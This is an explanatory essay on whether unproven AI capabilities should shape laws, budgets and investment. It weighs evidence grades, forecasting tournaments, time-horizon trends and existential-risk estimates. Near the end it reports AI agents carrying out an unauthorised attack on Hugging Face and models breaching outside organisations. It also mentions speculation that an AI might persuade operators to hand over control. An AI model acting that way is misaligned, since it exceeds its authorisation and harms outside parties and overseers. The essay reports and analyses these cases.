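# Should Hypothetical Future AI Capabilities Shape Present Policy and Investment?

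## What is a hypothetical AI capability, and which decisions depend on it?

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly since the early 2020s, and many decisions about AI now concern systems that nobody has built. A legislature may write safety rules for models more powerful than any on the market. A company may order data centres that will pay for themselves only if future models do far more than present ones. People disagree about how much weight these decisions should give to such unproven abilities, compared with changes that are almost sure to arrive soon.

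A capability is something an AI system can do, as distinct from the effect this has once people use it. For example, imitating a person's voice is a capability, and the money fraudsters steal by using the imitation is an effect. The effect can come years after the capability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from more than 30 countries and international bodies, observes that healthcare AI systems with human-level diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years before they are widely used. Software developers adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years. The effect also depends on "how different actors respond", according to the report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

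A hypothetical capability is one that nobody has shown any existing system to have. Bengio and colleagues point out that it is hard to prove that a system cannot do something, because test results depend heavily on the examples chosen and the wording of the request. Some capabilities therefore count as hypothetical only because no one has tested for them thoroughly enough. A near-certain near-term development, which some writers call a short-term inevitability, is an outcome so close and so likely that people dispute only its date or size.

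### Four grades of evidence

Capabilities lie on a continuous scale from hypothetical to near-certain, and a capability's place on it depends in large part on the evidence. That evidence comes in roughly four grades: effects seen in real use, capability shown only in tests, capability expected from a measured trend, and capability inferred from argument alone.

Voice-cloning fraud already has victims. A fraudster copies a relative's voice, phones the family pretending to be in distress and asks for money. The FBI gave AI-related scams their own section for the first time in its report on internet crime in 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives the totals as 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. AARP, the US organisation for older people, attributes $352 million of that to older adults. Investment scams made up $632 million of the losses, according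 to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, which leaves about $261 million for every other kind. None of these figures is specific to voice cloning, and the FBI thinks the whole count may be too low, so the harm from cloned voices is clearly real but we can only guess its size.

A simulated attack on a computer network is weaker evidence, because the model has done the thing, but only in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes an exercise called The Last Ones, in which a model must take over a mock corporate network in 32 steps. The institute, a government body, estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026, finished 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished before. But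 the mock network had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. (This is a general trouble with tests. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evaluation gap": systems often do well under controlled conditions and worse outside them.)

The same exercises show how fast a capability can stop being hypothetical. Mythos Preview at first failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower. The AI Security Institute later reported that a newer version of the same model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, though no new product had come out in between. The institute had also written that more models with such abilities were likely, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A competitor catching up is a fair example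 of a near-certain near-term development, because in April 2026 there was little doubt that it would happen, even if one could argue over which company would do it and in which month.

AI systems that can do tasks that take a person weeks are further off, and the case for expecting them rests on a trend. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the testing organisation METR, defines a system's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the system is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. The horizon measures difficulty on tasks drawn mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system works unattended for eight hours or that it can do every eight-hour job.

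METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, which Scientific American dates to 4 June 2026, puts the recent doubling time at four months and gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours. A horizon of two working weeks, or 80 hours, is a little under three doublings away. That would take about eleven months at the faster pace and about nineteen at the slower one. Counting from early 2026, both lead to 2027, the year in which Anthropic expects tasks of that length to come within reach if the trend holds.

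Requiring more reliability makes the forecast date much later. Using an 80% success rate and the slower doubling rate, Bengio and colleagues project that AI will complete software tasks lasting several days only by 2030. METR has also warned since May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so a forecast about tasks lasting weeks extrapolates well beyond that limit.

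There is no such trend line to extend for an AI system that builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic says of this prospect, usually called recursive self-improvement, that "we are not there yet" and that it is "not inevitable", but argues that it is plausible. Its argument is that most progress in AI comes from incremental work, in which people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that models already do much of this work well. For example, Mythos Preview made a piece of training code about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. People still judge which problems to pursue, but models may eventually acquire that skill too.

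The argument depends most on that last step, which has the least evidence behind it. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down a wrong path and prompted a Claude model for a next step. A second Claude model rated the first model's choice as better than the researcher's 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's move had been a strong one, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic grants that today's methods may never produce good research judgement. These results measure related abilities and come from a company that sells the systems, and it takes an inference to conclude from them that an AI could design its successor.

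### What the words hide

The everyday contrast between "hypothetical" and "inevitable" confuses the grade of evidence for an outcome with its probability. "Hypothetical" can describe a one-in-three chance or a one-in-a-billion chance. The usual tool for telling them apart is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a certain misuse of AI would cost $3 billion if it happened and nothing if it did not. At one chance in three, the expected loss is ⅓ × $3 billion + ⅔ × $0 = $1 billion. At one chance in a billion, it is $3. A safeguard that costs $10 million and is sure to work is therefore well worth buying at the higher probability but not at the lower one.

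Estimates for AI tend to fall in the part of this range where the word "hypothetical" is least helpful. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. Both numbers are open to doubt, but they are far above one in a billion, and dismissing the scenario as "hypothetical" treats it as if it were that unlikely.

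"Inevitable" has a different problem, which is that it can hide a choice. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, the policy writer Dean Ball predicts that companies run almost entirely by AI will outcompete companies that employ people, and remarks that the future "does not unfold by show of hands, not even in a democracy". Yet his own prediction has conditions attached. It applies if "no legal barrier prevents this", and only in sectors that permit the competition. Whether to put up a barrier is something legislators decide. (Ball would answer that such companies would then set up in another country, which may be right, but that is a claim about how a choice would turn out.)

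Calling an AI development "inevitable" can also involve assuming that people will adopt whatever is technically possible. Driverless cars are the standard warning against this assumption. Experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite expect only limited deployment even in 2030, because of cultural resistance, missing infrastructure and regulators' objections. "Inevitable" may mean that the capability is coming, that people will use it, or that nobody will stop it, and each of these claims needs separate evidence.

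### Laws, budgets and investments

Four kinds of decision depend on capabilities that nobody has demonstrated: laws, public budgets, companies' safety budgets and capital investment. They differ in who bears the consequences of a mistake and in how easily anyone can undo it.

Because laws bind everyone and are slow to change, Ball demands much more confidence in a prediction before he recommends a law than before he acts on it in his own life. He opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced models, although he suspected that models would soon pose new biological and cybersecurity risks. He was unsure of the timing and nature of the threat, and he thought that models could not yet reflect on their work and correct it well enough to be dangerous. He publicly promised to reconsider if that changed. When OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason step by step, he decided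 that this capability was no longer hypothetical, and he later supported the successor bill, SB 53. The risk of such caution is that waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared", as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) puts it.

Public budgets pay for research, for testing bodies such as the AI Security Institute and for emergency planning. Most of this spending is easier to reverse than a statute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that government agencies include the early arrival of very capable AI in their contingency planning, and that they base changes of plan on signs anyone can observe. Two of its proposed signs are similar to examples above: AI systems that complete multiweek software projects on their own, and AI systems that automate more than half of AI research. Under this approach, governments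 would plan for a hypothetical capability and watch for signs of it well before spending large sums on it.

Companies also act on capabilities they have not seen when they decide how much to spend on making their own models safe. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This capability was hypothetical in the strict sense, since nobody had shown that the models had it. The safeguards mainly burdened the developers, who paid for them, and users whose harmless requests were blocked.

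Of the four, capital investment involves by far the most money. By early 2026, according to the same authors, Meta had announced plans to spend $65 billion on computing infrastructure and OpenAI $500 billion, in expectation of gains that had not arrived. They call this spending a bet on uncertain returns. Unlike most laws based on forecasts, the spending also makes the forecast more likely to come true. The computing power behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and investors' money buys that growth. If revenue disappoints and the money stops, capabilities will improve more slowly, and the forecast that justified the spending will fail partly for that reason.

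### Overpopulation on Mars

The dispute over whether hypothetical AI capabilities deserve attention yet is older than the current models. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said in an interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for "the same reason that I don't work ...". He said Mars might have that problem in hundreds of years, and people might die of it, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now", and he worried more about jobs. Fortune (2016) reported that he repeated the comparison a year later and added that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

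The best-known answer comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In his October 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he argues that when to start worrying about a problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. Russell also objects to Ng's comparison with Mars, which makes the problem sound remote because nobody is moving billions of people there, whereas companies and governments are already putting huge resources into increasingly capable AI. Russell thinks a better comparison is a plan to move all of humanity to Mars with "no consideration for what we might breathe, drink, or eat" there.

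Russell's case did not depend on the danger being close. In 2016 he had written that there were "probably decades" in which to prepare. So the two men could have agreed on when the danger would arrive and still disagreed about what to do.

The asteroid example favours Russell's argument, though, because the astronomers in it have measured the asteroid's path and know that it will hit. Ng was talking about something he thought might never come, or might be thousands of years away. He also did not know how anyone could usefully work on the problem. The asteroid example does not address this second objection, since people know roughly what deflecting an asteroid would involve. Russell addresses it at the end of his article, where he says work could begin at once on replacing the standard design, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people have specified. He wants to replace it because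 people cannot specify their objectives completely. If this research is workable, Ng's second objection fails however distant the danger is. Otherwise, even someone who was right about the danger in 2015 would not have known from that what to fund.

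## How accurate have forecasts of AI capabilities been?

Ng and Russell were both making forecasts, and in 2015 there was little track record to judge them by. There is more now, but it is easy to cherry-pick. People have been predicting what AI will do since the 1950s and nobody keeps a complete list, so critics of either the optimists or the sceptics can find a failed prediction to quote. Famous predictions are mainly useful for seeing exactly what went wrong. Questions that somebody wrote down in advance and put to many people are better evidence, because nobody could choose them for how they turned out.

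### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. The ten years end in November 2026, and demand for radiologists has grown. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that US programmes offered a record 1,208 training posts in radiology in 2025, and that radiologists earned 48% more on average than in 2015. In Steve Lohr's New York Times article *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025), Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

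Hinton's advice depended on two predictions, one about what AI would be able to do and one about how that would affect jobs. The first was at least partly right. Mousa describes models that match or beat radiologists on tests of reading scans. But most of them detect only a single kind of finding, many do worse in hospitals whose images they weren't trained on, and radiologists spend much of their working time on other tasks. A student who acted on the second prediction would have given up a well-paid career.

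In April 2019, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis (cars that carry passengers with no driver) on the road the following year. Tesla opened its first paid service in June 2025, in Austin, Texas, with a small fleet and an employee in each car. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. Musk was therefore wrong about Tesla and about the numbers, but the capability did exist in one place at about the time he named. Because he was also selling cars, his promise is weak evidence of how well disinterested people forecast.

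Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, provides forecasts from disinterested people. Among other things, they predict when a "weakly general" AI will appear, meaning a single system that can pass a type of Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam and learn an old video game from limited play. In March 2023, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed a date of 23 August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters, so the predicted arrival was still about two years away. Part of the delay may come from the requirement that one system pass all four tests and that somebody run them, but the forecasters already knew about this requirement in 2023.

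Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025 and, unusually, later graded its predictions. In this month-by-month story, AI systems out-program the best human coders by March 2027 and then speed up AI research. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) points out that the scenario depends on AI agents having become "great at helping with AI research" by the end of 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65%, the 23 months from publication to March 2027 become about 35, which moves the superhuman coder to early 2028. People tend to grade their own vague predictions generously, so the numerical result deserves more trust.

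In July 2025, Brookings itself made a forecast in the other direction, arguing that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician, and so there was "plenty of time" to work on safety. Less than a year later, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had succeeded in speeding up training code. This is a company's account of its own product, but tuning training code is the kind of work a technician does, so Brookings's claim about agents was soon out of date.

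### A tournament with some of the answers in

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, provided the first good evidence that forecasters might be too cautious. In 2021 he arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores by June 2022 on MATH (a set of competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects). Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that the best score on MATH was 50.3%, against a forecast of 12.7%, and the best score on MMLU was 67.5%, against a forecast of 57.1%.

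Steinhardt repeated the exercise for 2023, and the forecasts were again too low. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, superforecasters missed by the widest margins, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt did best. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts guessed even lower than forecasters did. Both accounts agree that the forecasts were too low, but the contest had so few questions that it is hard to conclude more than that.

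The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was much larger, with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran it from June to October 2022. Some participants were superforecasters and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate or biological threats. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages and wrote out their reasons. They could win money for accuracy and for reasoning that improved other people's forecasts.

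Nobody can pay out on a question about 2100, so for questions beyond 2030 the institute used "reciprocal scoring". Each participant also predicted what the other participants would say and earned a better score for coming close. (This rewards accuracy about the world only if the other participants are accurate.)

The questions with near dates do not need this method, and 38 of the 172 now have answers. Four of those 38 concern what AI systems can do. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long passages.

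| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Even a good forecaster is sometimes surprised, since events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, but all four of these surprises were in the same direction. Faster progress in language models pushed up all four results, so they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent misses would be. The superforecasters also underestimated training costs. They expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, but by mid-2023 a leak had put GPT-4's cost at $63 million, according to Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*.

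The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology, so their better results in the table may not reflect a better understanding of AI. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to take 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air a year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all the resolved questions in their own fields, the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters.

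Individuals in both groups also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not beat the formula either. The institute explains that many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which a simple formula predicts well. The result puts some burden of proof on forecasters who expect an AI trend to change, but it does not justify assuming that every trend will continue.

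### Later forecasts and the hardest tests

Forecasters have continued to underestimate some AI progress since 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. In November and December 2025, it asked them to predict the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately afterwards.

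The experts' forecast was too low by only roughly three programming problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and the forecast of 14% meant about two. Earlier models had solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one.

In April and May 2026 the institute asked about METR's time horizon, this time at 80% reliability. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert also put an eight-hour horizon at 2030, and the median superforecaster at 2028. Getting from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about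 1.4 doublings, or less than ten months even at the slower pace of one doubling every seven months. The experts' date therefore makes sense only if progress slows sharply, or if many of them answered before they saw the May figure. (METR may also struggle to confirm the milestone when it comes, because a model that good at 80% reliability would have a 50% horizon well beyond the 16 hours that its tasks can measure.)

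The same panel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can match people across most mental work, to arrive much later. Experts give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median year is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047. The institute's definition is very demanding, so these dates are not necessarily too late in the way the coding forecasts were. A system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, so falling short in a single occupation would be enough to delay the date.

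Scores on the hardest tests have risen so fast that a forecast a few months old can be badly wrong. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the test exhausted, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had cut the set from 50 problems to 43 in June while correcting errors, but the corrections do not account for a rise of that size.

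ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra reached 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory, but the foundation treats 62.7% as the score comparable with those of other models.

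A low score on a new test is poor evidence that the test will stay hard. Scores on the first ARC-AGI test rose from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* recounts that this led many people to expect real progress to take years. But in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%.

Some forecasts based on extrapolating trends have been about right. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extrapolated trends had long predicted that AI systems would overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters on its own set of questions. An AI won the summer Metaculus Cup in September, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The ten best bots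 trailed a team of ten professionals by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 in summer 2026, a gap that Wilson (2026) calls statistically insignificant in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) withdrew his view of a year earlier that the best models could not compete with top human forecasters. He now works with a company that builds such systems, but the tournament scores do not depend on him.

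Since 2021, people answering fixed questions about AI test scores have mostly guessed too low. This pattern should not be treated as a rule, for two reasons. First, spending and computing power grew exceptionally fast during this period, and forecasters who have learned to guess a bit higher each time will do badly if that growth stops. Second, organisers ask about tests that models are failing, and a score near zero has much more room to rise unexpectedly than to fall.

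### From test scores to effects

Forecasts of AI's effects in the world have a different record, based on less evidence. Biology is a rare case where researchers have measured the effect directly. Models had been scoring well on written biology tests, and the worry that they would help novices make biological weapons motivated the extra safeguards of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of such help. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Half could use AI models, and the other half had only the internet.

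Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference too small to be meaningful. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A combined estimate put its success on a typical task at 1.4 times that of the other group, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with a slight hindrance or a large benefit. Predictions from the written tests that novices would soon be competent in the laboratory were wrong about the models of mid-2025. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and it cannot show what the models of 2026 would do.

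Business adoption has also grown more slowly than test scores. The share of US firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures discussed in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). That is fast for a business technology, but much slower than the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. A firm that uses AI once counts the same in the survey as a firm that has reorganized around it, so the survey is a poor guide to how much work AI does.

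These cases, along with the radiologists and the robotaxis, suggest that AI's effects tend to arrive later than its capabilities lead people to expect. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about test scores, because nobody chose the cases in advance. A prominent exception is AI agents taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. Researchers had long discussed this possibility and critics had long called it science fiction, but in 2026 it happened in real systems. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its agents had probably carried out an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

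*AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times, argues that such incidents came less from mysterious new capabilities than from flaws in oversight and engineering, which known security practices can fix. It adds that the AI-enabled hacking in the news used faster or more sophisticated versions of traditional methods. Anthropic's badly configured tests fit this reading. Flawed engineering explains why the agents could reach outside systems, but the old prediction was that agents would take such opportunities when they had them, and it did not assume good engineering. The editorial is more convincing about severity, because a break-in by familiar methods is little evidence that AI will soon have unprecedented abilities.

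### Whose expertise counts?

Hinton knew as much as anyone about neural networks, but his forecast was wrong because he misjudged what radiologists do. Forecasts about systems that do not exist yet often have this problem. Engineers may be the best judges of whether a method will improve, but its effects also depend on hospitals, regulators, customers and criminals, and engineers have no special knowledge of these groups.

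In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the dispute over whether AGI would transform society is mostly not technical. People disagree about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead one can sensibly predict technology, and whether technological progress speeds up or levels off in the long run. These questions are about history and philosophy as much as computers, so Fisher and Severini want a wider range of people to count as experts. Their case is strongest for distant forecasts. In 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted, based on a general view that technology accelerates, that humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023. Extending a measured trend has worked better than any theory of history for predicting the next year's test scores.

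The 2022 tournament used the word "expert" loosely. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only a fraction of the participants. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement with a long-standing concern about AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in catastrophe. The superforecasters had earned their reputation mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics, and Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence that their skill carries over to AI or to distant events.

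Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group changed the other's views much over months of argument, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the far future but not about the next few years, so the near-term questions could do little to distinguish them from the other participants. When the institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their view of long-term risk, it found almost no correlation. Experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 about eight times as high as superforecasters did, and accuracy on near-term questions, such as those about mathematics tests, gave no reason to trust one group's estimate over the other's.

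## Can policy rest on probabilities that cannot be checked?

No one will ever be able to check the tournament's best-known forecasts, which concern human extinction. If AI kills everyone by 2100, no one will be left to score them. If it doesn't, forecasters who said 3% and those who said one in a million can all claim to have been right, although the two probabilities would justify very different laws.

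In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use such numbers at all. They consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind and use its results as evidence. The table shows the participants' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of each group answered below the lower quartile, and a quarter above the upper one.

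| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | too close to 0% to read off the graph | 0.38% | 1% |

An AI expert at the upper quartile and a superforecaster at the lower quartile differ at least a hundredfold in their estimates. Simple surveys produce an even wider spread. In one survey of 1,321 AI researchers, cited for comparison in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), answers ranged from 0% to 100%, though the question also covered a permanent and severe loss of human power. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which treats the danger as serious, notes that there is no standard way to calculate this probability, informally called "p(doom)" in the field, and that people mean different things by "doom".

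### No past cases and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must be able to defend the probabilities it acts on. They see only three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic: counting past cases, calculating from a theory, or pointing to a record of good judgement. They argue that all three fail for extinction from AI, though they do not think that probabilities for one-off events are meaningless.

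An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one, and a different reasonable choice of class might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these has any bearing on whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than people, or lose control of it. They admit that no reference class is uniquely correct, so the difference between AI and car insurance is one of degree.

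Even thousands of past cases may not help much in estimating the chance of the most extreme outcomes. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a dataset of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which attacks become steadily rarer as the death toll rises. Extending that trend to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But if the trend steepens very slightly beyond the data, the chance could be a thousand times lower.

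A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but this assumption is much less secure than anything in the asteroid model, and it has no bearing on whether people would keep control.

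Forecasters are left with judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the reasons the tournament's forecasters gave included few quantitative models and were mostly speculation that anyone might offer. For example, forecasters speculated that an AI might talk the operators of critical systems into handing over control, that it might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold and accidentally wipe out humanity, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

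Intuitive probability estimates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 2%. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just heard. AI experts have thought about the question for longer and may be harder to sway, but the result is a good reason not to treat a survey percentage as a measurement.

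Agreement among forecasters would not prove much either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports estimates from 241 language models, built by 33 developers, on the same question the AI researchers had answered. The middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Developers train these models on much of the same text, so the models may be repeating a figure common in it. Forecasters who read the same reports can converge for the same reason.

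### Telling a good forecaster from an exaggerator

A forecaster with no data and no theory could still point to past successes as a reason to be trusted. Organisers of forecasting contests measure accuracy with scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens gets (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 for that question. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In this example it is ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22, and the best possible score is 0.

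Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each answer a large set of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, but never goes below 1%, so when the true probability is one in a million, G overstates it ten thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many questions it would take for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

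Their answer is about a hundred million with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. G's habit barely worsens its score because it matters on only 1% of the questions. On nearly all of those, the event doesn't happen, and the habit adds at most 0.01² = 0.0001 to G's Brier score for the question. Writing ε for G's floor of 0.01, F's average advantage over all the questions is on the order of ε² (one in ten thousand) under the logarithmic score and ε³ (one in a million) under the Brier score.

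Chance affects the scores far more than this. The variance on a single question is around 0.1, so chance moves the average over N questions by about √(0.1/N). To make that smaller than F's advantage, N must be on the order of 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score, which is 100⁴ or a hundred million, and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which is 100⁶ or a trillion.

These figures are higher than necessary because F and G answer different questions, and either may get luckier ones. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. About 1,000 of those would concern events with a true chance below 1%. About five of these events would happen, whereas G's forecasts implied ten. Organisers who asked only about rare events could therefore detect G's error with about 1,000 questions, so Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the difficulty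 when they call this kind of error "empirically undetectable".

Still, no forecaster has a record that long on rare events. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) analyses data from the Good Judgment Project, a contest that named the top 1% of its forecasters each year superforecasters. The data cover 44 superforecasters and 123 events, 23 of which occurred. A record of that size is good evidence of accuracy on events with a one-in-five chance, but almost none on events with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Even a record covering a thousand rare events would help only if those events resembled losing control of an AI, which is again the problem of the missing reference class.

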